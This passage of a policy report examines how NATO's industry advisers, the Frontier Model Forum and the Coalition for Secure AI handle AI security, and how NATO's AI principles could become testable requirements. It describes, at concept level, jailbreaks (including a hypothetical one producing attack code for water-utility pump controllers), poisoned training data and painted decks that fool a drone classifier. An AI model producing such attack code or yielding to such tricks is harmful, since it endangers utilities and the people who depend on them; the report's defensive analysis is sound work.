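The final report goes formally to the deputy head of NATO's armaments staff. The study group's chair also briefs the sponsor in person for 20 minutes, with another ten for questions, and briefs NIAG's plenary separately. The sponsor's team then fills in an assessment form on the study. The 2006 guide allowed one month for this, while the NATO Industrial Advisory Group's *NIAG study on Joint Air Power Strategy Implementation* (2019) asks for the form "preferably within 3 months".

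A useful report can lead to a statement of what equipment NATO needs or to a standardisation agreement, which sets common technical rules for the Allies' forces. A drone manufacturer may then have to meet a contract requirement that its engineer helped to draft.

The published procedure does not oblige anyone to take this last step, or to explain why not. The assessment form comes from the sponsor, and the CNAD has no matching duty to answer each recommendation. Esposito conceded that the use of studies requested by armaments groups was "not always clear". He also named successes, including work on protecting large aircraft from ground-launched missiles, which led to equipment on American transport aircraft. He had an interest in presenting the group well, but the example suggests that studies reach the forces when a buyer already wants the answer.

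NIAG publishes few of its reports, and apparently none on AI, so outsiders can seldom check how its advice affects NATO's decisions. The nearest example is a 2015 study on controlling unmanned vehicles. One participant, the software company Rapita Systems, reports that 50 people from NATO countries met for three days at the Portuguese naval academy. They designed a common model for exchanging data, so that one system could control vehicles in the air, on land, on the water and underwater. It is unclear which Allies used the model.

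The start of the 2019 study on air power is better documented than its end. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command that plans future forces, sponsored the study and wanted companies to say how future aircraft and systems could be designed to work together. The notice went out in March, the exploratory group was to meet in May, and ACT hoped for a report by the end of October. The study was unclassified, but the notice limited release of the report to NATO members and certain partner countries.

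For other studies, the public can often see only the title. Priem's examples include a study on adopting big data in NATO and one on unmanned vehicles for hunting submarines. A researcher can't learn from a title whether the group considered data poisoning or whether its members disagreed about it.

One report that did become public shows how a sponsor can narrow the advice beforehand. According to a study of transatlantic defence trade by the NATO Industrial Advisory Group (NIAG, 2013), the CNAD commissioned an earlier study on the subject in 2007. The CNAD wanted measures that Allies could implement, but told NIAG not to propose changes to their laws or regulations. The earlier study still produced 18 recommendations. However, Esposito blamed American export rules for some of the difficulty, so the instruction kept NIAG from addressing part of the problem.

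### Slow studies and quicker advice

Under the 2006 timetable, a sponsor that began drafting a proposal in November 2026 would get funding in December 2027 and the report in about March 2029. By then the navies might have replaced the classifier twice. ACT allowed only about six months for the 2019 study, so the work itself can go faster. Much of the delay comes from waiting for the yearly budget.

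The process is still too slow. According to ADS, the British trade association for aerospace and defence companies, the Portuguese delegation proposed a study on its own initiative at a NIAG plenary in Bucharest in late 2025. Delegates thought the subject important, but the report was not expected until 2028. ADS also complained that the plenary received no account of the CNAD's latest meeting. Without one, advisers can hardly judge which of their studies still matter.

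NIAG has quicker ways to give advice. It can write a position paper, send experts to a workshop or exercise, or set up an interface group that a NATO programme can consult over a longer period. During the Covid-19 pandemic it produced an unsolicited, unpaid report on defence supply. NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) has a standing group with NIAG members, and ACT's *Industry's Strategic Voice* (2025) mentions AI and autonomous systems among the subjects they discuss. In June 2025 NIAG signed a non-competitive partnership with NATO's technology agency, NCIA, according to the agency's *NATO Summit* (2025).

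For the harbour drone, a workshop could warn the navies about painted decks within weeks. But it would be a poor basis for a standard, because the navies would have only the attendees' opinions and no agreed report to test them against.

### Which companies get in

National delegations control who receives a request for experts, and the 2019 notice also left entry to NATO headquarters to the delegations there. An expert without security clearance could attend only if the delegation was willing to escort them for the whole visit.

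National control makes sense because a government may know that a hostile state has invested in a start-up, and NATO's small staff can't vet thousands of companies itself. But the arrangement favours firms that the delegation already knows. A language model developer that doesn't belong to a defence association may never see the request, even if its engineers know more about prompt injection than anyone in the study group. A head of delegation who works for a defence company may also have a conflict of interest, since they may have to pass an opportunity to a competitor.

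Countries don't have equal influence either. Esposito said that the larger ones had historically dominated NIAG and that many newer Allies had joined NATO without being fully prepared to take part. He said this about 17 years ago, but a country with few defence companies still has fewer experts to nominate.

At the Bucharest plenary, the British delegation warned that people might see NIAG as representing only traditional industry and overlooking small firms and newer defence companies. This is a serious risk for advice on AI, because much of the expertise lies outside the traditional arms industry. Counting thousands of small companies as represented doesn't solve the problem. It would be more useful to report how many of them had an engineer in a study group, which NIAG could do without revealing anything secret.

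### The 2026 strategy

Allied leaders endorsed the Strategy for Industry-NATO Cooperation at their summit in Ankara in July 2026. It replaces a framework from 2013 and sets out NATO's plans for the next three years, after which the Allies will review it. Most of it concerns producing more weapons and adopting new technology faster. It mentions AI only in passing, in a description of a project to protect undersea infrastructure in the Baltic.

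The strategy has eight principles. The first, control by the nations, matters most in practice. Allies must approve new areas of cooperation case by case, and NATO must coordinate closely with them when it deals with their companies. The fourth combines openness with equal treatment. Information that NATO gives to industry may not favour individual companies, and anything it offers in a joint forum must be open to industry from all Allies. The other principles are voluntary participation, trust and transparency, consistency, mutual benefit, multinational cooperation, and compliance with existing procurement and security rules.

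These two principles can conflict. NATO has used the Allies' defence ministries to share a classified summary of the equipment it needs with security-cleared defence companies. Some restriction is necessary to protect secrets, but it means that a drone start-up without clearance learns less than an established rival that has it. NATO also plans an unclassified version for innovators and small firms, which should reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

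The strategy covers the whole life of a piece of equipment but concentrates on the pre-competitive phase, before a contract goes out to tender. At this stage the navies can ask manufacturers what a classifier can realistically do. Once they invite bids, the same conversation could give one bidder an unfair advantage, so stricter procurement rules apply. The strategy promises that taking part in early consultations will neither prevent companies from competing later nor unfairly help them, but it does not explain how NATO will ensure this. Giving every bidder the study that shaped the requirement would be a sensible safeguard.

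The most visible change is the NATO Front Door for Industry, a new online entry point that already has a web page. It is meant to bring together tenders from across NATO, opportunities to test products and a calendar of consultations. It should help small companies find out whom to approach. But NATO intended it mainly as a source of information, and a company that wants to place an expert in a NIAG study will probably still need its national delegation.

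NATO also plans a series of tabletop exercises, with companies involved in the planning. The exercises will rehearse a sudden rise in weapons production during a crisis, not AI security, but a planner from the drone's manufacturer could introduce an AI problem. For example, if a shortage forces the factory to fit a different camera, somebody has to retest the classifier before the drones go out on patrol.

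The strategy has no direct legal or funding effect. The CNAD was supposed to develop an implementation plan with the details by October 2026, after consulting NIAG. By early December there was no clear public sign that the plan existed. The strategy includes no commitment to publish it, so the CNAD may have finished on time without telling the public. Companies should ask their delegation for the plan and check whether it gives anyone a deadline for answering industry's advice, since the strategy sets none.

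### Other boards, committees and conferences

NIAG is easy to confuse with other parts of NATO that deal with companies. The Defence Industrial Production Board also reports to the CNAD, but senior representatives of the Allies sit on it. The Digital Policy Committee sets NATO's policy on digital systems and has industry experts in its subgroups. The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which works on the AI principles, is separate from both.

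| Body or event | Who takes part | A question about the harbour drone that fits | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIAG | Senior industrialists, in national delegations | Which defences against painted decks are practical? | Studies and advice |
| Defence Industrial Production Board | Senior representatives of the Allies | Can factories double production if one chip supplier fails? | Recommendations on production and supply |
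| Digital Policy Committee | The Allies, with military, civilian and industry experts in subgroups | How should the drone send an alert to another Ally's ship? | Digital policy and interoperability standards |
| Large conferences | Officials and company representatives | Who else is working on this problem? | Contacts, discussion notes and statements of intent |

Conferences are easier to enter than study groups, and they can raise good questions. At the NATO-Industry Forum in 2019, one discussion group's questions included what alarms companies were building into their tools to warn of tampered data. The first outcome listed in the notes is the need for NATO to harness the power of AI (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023). A sponsor could turn the question about alarms into a study, but it could do little with that outcome.

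### What NATO told companies in November 2026

NATO leaders addressed companies at three events within a week in November 2026. Two American government bodies organised the first, a forum in Rome on 12 November, to expand transatlantic defence cooperation (NATO, 2026). The other two dealt more directly with AI and civilian technology.

At NATO Edge, the technology agency's conference in Izmir, Turkey, Deputy Secretary General Radmila Shekerinska told companies on 17 November that they were "strategic partners" and not just service providers, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO urges defence tech firms to act as 'partners' in global security* (2026). She recommended using AI to find vulnerabilities and detect threats, and said human oversight should remain in place at all times. She also asked companies to secure every step of the supply chain and to be ready to operate during a conflict.

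The annual NATO Cyber Defence Conference followed in Brussels on 18 November. *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that NATO acknowledges it increasingly depends on commercial digital infrastructure outside military control to communicate and move forces. Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the assistant secretary general responsible for cyber policy, called for realistic exercises in sharing information, keeping services running and deciding who gets help first. He also discussed using AI securely and coping when AI systems fail.

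Deciding who gets help first is the hardest of these tasks to put off until a crisis. If an attack cripples a cloud provider that serves both a navy and a hospital, the company needs to know which service to restore first, and the navy can't simply give it orders. An exercise could show whether the company's contracts settle which comes first.

Neither event appears to have produced a commitment on AI. The multinational project that Shekerinska inaugurated at NATO Edge concerns access to commercial satellite launches. After the Cyber Defence Conference, NATO said it intended to deepen cooperation with the cyber industry. A commitment would have named the companies taking part in the first exercise, its date and the official responsible for acting on the results.

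## How company-led forums choose members, vote and share information

In a NATO Industrial Advisory Group study, governments approve the subject and national delegations choose the experts. In a company-led forum, the companies decide both and usually fund the work themselves. Two such forums on AI security differ in how open they are. The Frontier Model Forum's six members all develop frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) and share confidential information with each other. The Coalition for Secure AI does its technical work in public and lets any programmer contribute.

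### A closed forum of six developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026 these six were still its only members. The Forum is a US non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, the category for trade associations. According to its *Our mission* page, members' fees fund it and a board of their representatives oversees it.

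The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names one board member from each of its six member companies. At least four of them work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. This is normal for a trade association, but it means that people whose job is to deal with governments oversee much of the security work. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, or about $500,000 per member if fees supplied all of it. A body of that size has to rely on its members for most of its technical knowledge.

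The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the entry conditions. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely used for at least 12 months, so a developer can trail the leaders by some months and still qualify. The company must publicly acknowledge that such models endanger public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks. It must also have a safety review that could delay or stop a release, support outside research, and take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

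Meeting these conditions shows that a company has safety procedures, but not that they work. A developer whose reviews have never delayed a release could meet all of them. The published conditions also don't specify who judges an application, or whether one member can keep out a competitor. The admission rules matter more now that members receive warnings that others don't. SpaceX's AI division and all the Chinese developers are outside the Forum, and a trick that works against six companies' models may well work against theirs.

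The Frontier Model Forum has four workstreams. AI-Bio covers models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and AI-Cyber covers models that could help someone break into computers. AI Security covers protecting the models themselves, for instance from theft. Frontier AI Frameworks covers the written rules a developer uses to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if it finds them. By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports.

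The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund set up by its founding members and several philanthropists. One grant paid for a 322-question test of practical virology, which both regulators and developers can use. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund until the institute announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum then took over. Because the Forum is the developers' own association and now awards grants for research that might embarrass them, having an outside panel choose the recipients would be a sensible precaution.

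The Forum has a policy against lobbying, though informing politicians and persuading them can be hard to tell apart. Chris Meserole, its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that he would not advocate specific policy measures. Later in the same statement, he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, one of which the Forum runs, instead of creating new ones (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

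### How members share a dangerous discovery

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that experts and lawyers from the companies had spent about a year defining its scope. Before that, the Forum had practised sharing less sensitive material. For example, when Anthropic published several ways around its models' safeguards, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew.

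Suppose a tester at one member company finds a prompt that gets the company's model to write working attack code for a water utility's pump controllers, a request it normally refuses. A reproducible trick like this is called a jailbreak.

The company must first check that the agreement covers the discovery. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
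- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

Prompt wording that gets a model to write attack code is a vulnerability. The model's ability to write that code is a capability of concern, and the company may share information about that too. The price of the company's next model does not fit any of these categories.

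The company then decides whether to tell the others, since it is not obliged to. If it does, it sends the information through the Forum's confidential channel to teams working on the same risk at the other companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the nine purposes for which recipients may use shared information, all limited to safety and security. A recipient may test a reported prompt on its own model, train the model to refuse it or set up an alert for users who enter it, but may not use shared attack code to build a better programming assistant.

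The Forum's public description of the process includes no deadline for a repair and no duty to tell the sender whether another company's model failed in the same way. It also describes no way for the water utility to learn of the danger.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which had helped them make their models safer. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside the membership, starting with other frontier developers. These results are encouraging, but the update contained no figures, so readers cannot tell whether one company supplies nearly all the warnings while another only reads them. Without helping attackers, the Forum could publish how many reports members share each year, how many members contribute and how long repairs usually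 take.

### An open project with paid votes

The Coalition for Secure AI started in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a standards body that supplies the coalition's rules and staff. A year later it had more than 45 partner organisations, according to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025). Its leading sponsors then included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* reports that Meta has since joined them, so several companies belong to both forums.

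Anyone may comment on the Coalition for Secure AI's drafts for free. Contributing text or code is also free but requires signing a licence agreement. A vote on the governing board normally requires sponsorship, and the coalition's *Join Us* page lists the annual prices.

| Sponsor | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| Premier sponsor | $70,000 |
| General sponsor, 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| General sponsor, 500–1,999 employees | $19,000 |
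| General sponsor, 100–499 employees | $12,500 |
| General sponsor, 10–99 employees | $6,300 |
| General sponsor, fewer than 10 employees | $2,600 |
| Non-profit trade association, university, local government agency, or national agency from a developing economy | $1,300 |

Each sponsor may appoint one board member with one vote, so a start-up with eight employees has the same vote as Google but pays less than a twentieth as much. Premier sponsors, which pay more, and founding sponsors also get a seat on the technical steering committee, which plans and supervises each workstream's work. The board controls the scope of the work and gives final approval, but much of a document's content is developed before the board sees it, so a committee seat is probably worth more than a second board vote.

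The Coalition for Secure AI has two safeguards against control by its largest sponsors. Its *CoSAI TSC and Workstream Governance* (2024) currently reserves two or three committee seats for people from organisations that don't sponsor the coalition. The committee must also choose its representative on the board from these outside members, so that no sponsor gets two votes. However, the board appoints the outside members by consensus, which lets the sponsors choose who will check them. The first invitation went to OWASP, a software security non-profit, in March 2025, according to van der Veer's *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (2025). The chairs still come from large companies, with Google and Cisco chairing the board and IBM and Anthropic chairing the committee, according to the coalition's project page.

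### From a draft to an approved document

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the harbour drone wants the coalition to publish advice on detecting whether somebody has altered an image classifier. She posts a proposal in the relevant workstream's public files. For a major change, she must allow at least seven working days for comments. Ordinary changes pass by "lazy consensus", which treats silence as agreement.

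Approving the finished document is more demanding. The workstream's leaders first make sure that its contributors agree. The steering committee and the board then have five days to review the text, and more than half of the committee's voting members must approve it. Finally, the board has three to five days to raise objections. Reviewing a long technical document in five days is easier for a large company with full-time standards staff than for a hospital with only one network manager, who may not read it at all.

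A formal specification, which is exact enough for others to build software from, needs a "special majority" on the board. OASIS defines this as at least two thirds of all voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against. On a board of 40, a specification would need 27 votes in favour, and 11 votes against would stop it. It would also fail if 14 members didn't vote, because the two-thirds rule counts all members entitled to vote.

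OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) require the coalition to keep its discussions in public archives and post the outcome of every meeting. If a cloud company's employee proposed deleting a sentence about cloud failures, a reader could find the proposal and the reasons for it. Nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum can trace changes to its drafts in this way. Because the coalition's archives are public, it is the wrong place to report a jailbreak that still works.

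The coalition has four workstreams. One covers the software supply chain, meaning where a model and its components come from. Another helps defenders prepare for attackers who use AI, and a third develops checklists and scorecards for managing risk. The fourth, which is newer, covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as by running commands. In July 2025 the coalition published principles for securing agents and frameworks for defenders. It also maintains the CoSAI Risk Map, a public framework for finding, analysing and reducing security risks in AI systems.

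The Coalition for Secure AI's *CoSAI Charter* (2024) excludes some subjects, including bias, misinformation, and the use of AI to write malicious software or fraudulent e-mails. The founders had a reasonable case for a narrow scope, because a group that covered every harm from AI would finish little. But OASIS lets a project's board amend its binding scope only to narrow or clarify it. If a hospital joined today and wanted advice on preventing models from writing ransomware, it could not get the subject added, even if every sponsor voted for it. The Frontier Model Forum works on that problem, but the hospital can't join it.

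### Advice that outsiders can check

The Forum's May 2026 brief on sharing and reporting explains concepts clearly, but its instructions are vague. It recommends that governments define reportable incidents precisely, with concrete thresholds, but doesn't offer a definition or a threshold. It warns that deadlines shouldn't force companies to report before they understand what happened, but doesn't suggest a number of hours or days. Two developers could therefore follow all this advice and behave quite differently, and an inspector couldn't show that either had ignored it.

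Some of the advice would also benefit the companies that wrote it. The brief recommends that those who will have to report incidents help define what counts as an incident, and that voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report. The second recommendation is reasonable because companies will share less if each warning could bring a penalty. But a company could then tell five competitors about a serious flaw without having to tell a regulator. A better rule would protect sharing but require a separate report on any flaw above a stated level of danger.

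A checkable recommendation might read: "A developer that confirms a jailbreak for attacks on industrial controllers tells the other members within five working days." An auditor could compare the date the developer confirmed the jailbreak with the date it told the other members. The Frontier Model Forum has since moved in this direction with a framework for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites public comments until 21 December 2026.

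The Coalition for Secure AI's charter sets out planned work rather than finished guidance. Its supply-chain workstream is meant to work out how a buyer can tell who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since, and the charter proposes using cryptography for this.

For the harbour drone, the manufacturer would compute a short fingerprint from the finished classifier's file and sign it with a secret key. Before each patrol, the navy would compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the signed one. If an intruder had changed anything in the file, the two would not match. The navy could run this check without trusting the manufacturer's description of its security. The check would not detect false labels added to the training photographs, because the manufacturer would unknowingly sign the poisoned classifier. To detect those, the navy would need records of how the company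 collected and handled the photographs, which the workstream also intends to cover.

The charter's own deadlines are less demanding. Each founding workstream was due to produce a preliminary survey paper by the end of 2024, and a media event was planned for early 2025. Anyone can check whether these deadlines were met, but almost any paper would count as a preliminary survey.

### Choices for a new forum

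Suppose five companies that make harbour drones want to found a forum on attacks against their drones' classifiers. Whether the forum should be open depends mainly on what they plan to share. Like any security group, they need a closed channel for flaws that can still be exploited, such as a paint pattern that defeats every drone now at sea. If they also want to write a standard test, they should publish the drafts, because navies and university researchers will notice omissions that suit all five companies.

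Fees that rise with a company's size are fair, and so are equal votes. But as in NATO's industry studies, a small company may have no engineer to spare, so it may not take part even if its fee is low. The founders could pay for the time of a few members who have no product to sell, such as a port's security manager. It also helps to commit sponsors for several years, as the Frontier Model Forum does. Otherwise, one of five equal sponsors could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget whenever it dislikes a draft.

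Consensus produces a document that every member is willing to use, but any manufacturer could block a test that its own drone would fail, just as any Ally can block a text in NATO. A majority vote can keep the test in, but the outvoted company can then ignore it because the standard is voluntary. For most purposes, the best arrangement is to seek consensus, set a date for a vote if it fails, and publish the dissenters' reasons so that a navy can judge whether the test is unfair or merely inconvenient for them.

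The founders also have to decide what role to give government. The Frontier Model Forum has no government officials on its board, although it wants to explore sharing information with governments. According to OASIS's *Join an Open Project*, government agencies can sponsor a project and vote like any other sponsor. An official with a vote can stop companies from settling on whatever is easiest for them. However, outsiders may then assume the government has approved the result, and companies may say less about their failures if the official's agency can punish them.

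Observer status is usually the better choice for the drone forum. An official who attends without voting hears the arguments and can tell the navy what the final text leaves out. OASIS lets a project's board create non-voting seats for experts, which could serve this purpose. The companies could still discuss unrepaired flaws without the observer, provided they agree beforehand when to tell the navy.

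Companies can also choose not to found a new forum. In 2024, the founders of the Coalition for Secure AI complained that developers faced a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines. Two years later, Nvidia, one of the coalition's premier sponsors, started an Open Secure AI Alliance to build defences for AI agents, although the coalition already had a workstream on agents. Some big names were missing from the alliance, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. A water utility now has to compare advice from one more source without any extra staff.

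### When cooperation breaks antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm.

Warning a competitor about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement not to release a stronger model before the spring is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy, and good intentions may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an association that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers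 argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept the dangers of competition itself as a defence.

Many security measures fall between these two cases. If five drone manufacturers agree on a test for painted decks, navies can compare their products more easily. But if the test requires an expensive camera that only those five use, it also shuts out a sixth manufacturer whose drone may be just as safe.

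This problem reached the courts in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Public statements alone look like weak evidence, because the subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they shared an opinion. Even a weak case can be expensive, though. If it isn't dismissed early, the companies may have to hand over internal messages, and plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

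Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman's position is convincing on information sharing, because the Frontier Model Forum's members, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have been exchanging warnings since 2025. Amodei's request makes more sense for talks about delaying a model or limiting its abilities, because a lawyer would probably advise executives to leave such talks.

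The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meserole had similarly asked Congress in June to clarify which security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. The experts' caution is sensible, because a loosely written exemption could let the largest developers agree to delay a cheaper rival's product and justify the delay as a safety measure.

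Companies can learn from guidance what the regulators are likely to do, but their customers can still sue. Only Congress could give full protection against a case like the subscribers'. A law that did so should name the activities it covers, such as exchanging jailbreaks or test results. It should also include an expiry date and require the companies to keep records for the regulators.

Until then, a forum can reduce the risk through its own procedures. A lawyer should check each agenda, and members should keep prices, customers and release dates out of the discussion. If the forum needs to know how long repairs take, its secretary can collect each company's figures and circulate only the average. The Frontier Model Forum's lists of permitted subjects and uses serve the same purpose.

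Three of the Forum's members are planning a body that would test these limits. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported in mid-September that they were considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI safety. Its model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are going ahead without it and hope to launch the body by early 2027.

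The comparison with FINRA is weak without government oversight. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and most stockbrokers who deal with the public have to join. An AI developer could refuse to join the new body, or leave after an unwelcome decision. Those who stayed would be setting rules for one another without official approval. If the rules delayed a model, another group of subscribers could sue and use the written agreement as evidence.

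## Turning NATO's AI principles into requirements that can be tested

NATO Allies adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. The principles contain no numbers, so a navy can't test its harbour drone against them until somebody decides how quickly an operator must be able to overrule the drone, how often it may misjudge a boat and who keeps the results.

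### What the Allies agreed in 2021

In the strategy, NATO and the Allies promise to follow the principles at every stage in the life of the AI they develop or consider deploying.

| Principle | Commitment | What it leaves open for the harbour drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use comply with national and international law, including, where applicable, international humanitarian law and human rights law | Which law applies when the drone films civilian boats in peacetime? |
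| Responsibility and accountability | People develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and clear human responsibility ensures accountability | Who answers for a missed boat: the operator, the commander or the manufacturer? |
| Explainability and traceability | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures; NATO or the nations verify, assess and validate it | How much must the operator see of the reasons for a label? |
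| Reliability | AI has "explicit, well-defined use cases"; testing and assurance cover its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification | Does the defined use include fog? |
| Governability | AI serves its intended functions and allows appropriate human-machine interaction; people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour | How fast must an operator be able to step in? |
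| Bias mitigation | Developers and users take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets | Does the drone misjudge one country's fishing boats more often than another's? |

The word "appropriate" helped 30 governments agree on the principles, but it also makes several of them easy to satisfy. The strategy describes the principles as a baseline, states that some Allies already have their own, and leaves existing legal obligations unchanged.

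The 2021 text is brief on testing. It assigns NATO's test centres to develop best practices and recommends security certification for AI, with "tailored security audits" to stress-test systems. For the harbour drone, such an audit could mean hiring a team to paint decks until the classifier makes a mistake.

### What the 2024 revision added

The Allies revised the strategy in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) describes the new material on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEV&V) as "much more detailed and directive" than the old. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements suit the job. A drone whose requirements cover only summer weather could pass verification and still be unusable in winter.

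In the revised strategy, NATO plans "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing system, which will use test centres affiliated with DIANA, the NATO body that supports defence start-ups. The centres should be able to judge whether an AI application is safe and consistent with the six principles under a variety of technical and operational conditions. NATO also plans to recommend baseline practices for testing and certification. Allies are to take measurable steps to add AI to their forces through NATO's defence planning process, in which they agree on what each country should contribute.

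These commitments are better than those from 2021 because an outsider can ask whether the test centres exist and what they can do. But they concern only the capacity to test, and the public summary contains no deadline or pass mark. Nearly three years after adopting the principles, NATO also acknowledged that it still had to learn how mature the available laboratories, testers and certification bodies were.

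### The review board and its certification standard

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) is supposed to turn NATO's AI principles into practical standards. According to a summary of its founding published on 13 October 2022 (NATO, 2022), the board also has to build trust among the public, innovators and military users, and give Allies a place to exchange experience. It must also avoid putting "unnecessary barriers" in the way of adopting AI quickly.

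Each Ally nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO (2023) lists lawyers, engineers, military personnel and experts in ethics among the members. An Ally could therefore send an employee of the company that makes its drones. That would put industry inside the group that drafts the checks, whereas the NATO Industrial Advisory Group only advises from outside.

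On 7 February 2023, the board began its first big task, a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI that would include quality controls. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions show that new AI and data projects comply with international law and NATO's values. It was due by the end of 2023.

By early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that NATO had issued the standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, May 2024), written by an adviser at NATO headquarters, lists NATO's milestones on new technology since 2021, including the founding of the board but no certification standard. This omission is weak evidence, because most of the other entries are strategies and plans. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides stronger evidence, because the command co-chairs the board. Its long account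 of NATO's AI work describes the board's role without mentioning a finished standard. NATO may have completed a version for internal use, but companies can't prepare for certification without access to the requirements.

Even a finished standard would have limited reach. According to the board's founding text, NATO bodies must comply with the standard "once issued", while Allies may use the board's toolkits if they wish. NATO's headquarters, commands and agencies use AI mostly for office and analytical work, such as AI FELIX, a program that sorts and tags incoming documents. The standard would be compulsory for FELIX but optional for a navy's harbour drone, which can do far more damage.

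The planned standard is also a process standard: it covers how an organisation develops and manages AI. An assessor might check that the drone's manufacturer wrote a test plan, kept the results and named a responsible engineer, but the manufacturer could do all of that and still produce a drone that misses half the boats. Leaders of NATO's AI projects also periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Self-assessment takes few resources and can catch honest oversights, but a project leader with a deadline has little reason to record a failure.

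### Researchers who left blanks for the numbers

NATO's researchers have come closer to a testable requirement than the review board has in its published work. The NATO Science and Technology Organization runs research groups that countries pay for their own experts to join. One group, HFM-330, spent about four years on meaningful human control, the idea that people should have real influence over an AI system and not just formal responsibility for it.

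Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* names 15 members of the group from seven countries, including Australia, which is not a NATO member. Nearly all worked for government laboratories, research institutes or universities, and one worked for SIFT, an American research company. By contrast, company engineers write NATO industry studies.

The group built on six dimensions of human control from an earlier NATO team. They describe how far a person:

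- can choose among the possible courses of action
- can change the system's behaviour, either in real time or by setting limits beforehand
- has time to decide and act
- understands the situation
- understands the state of the system
- can predict how the system will behave

These dimensions help to identify what diplomats call nominal control, where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy. Suppose one sailor supervises 40 harbour drones and has two seconds to approve each decision. The navy can truthfully say that a human approved every decision, and it can blame the sailor for mistakes, but the sailor has very little control over what the drones do.

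For each dimension, the group drafted example requirements for designers and testers. One is that a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. Each project has to replace the words in square brackets with something measurable. This is sensible, because the right amount of time differs between a harbour drone and a missile defence system. It also means that whoever replaces the bracketed words decides how strict the principle is.

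The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* relates human control to the six principles and uses military scenarios, including one with an armed ground robot in a tunnel. The full report came out on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group identified 17 possible methods for keeping control, from design guidelines and measures of situational awareness to training for whole organisations. It found broad agreement on the need for human control but different views of what it means, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The group concluded that no single solution works everywhere and hoped that others would research the methods further.

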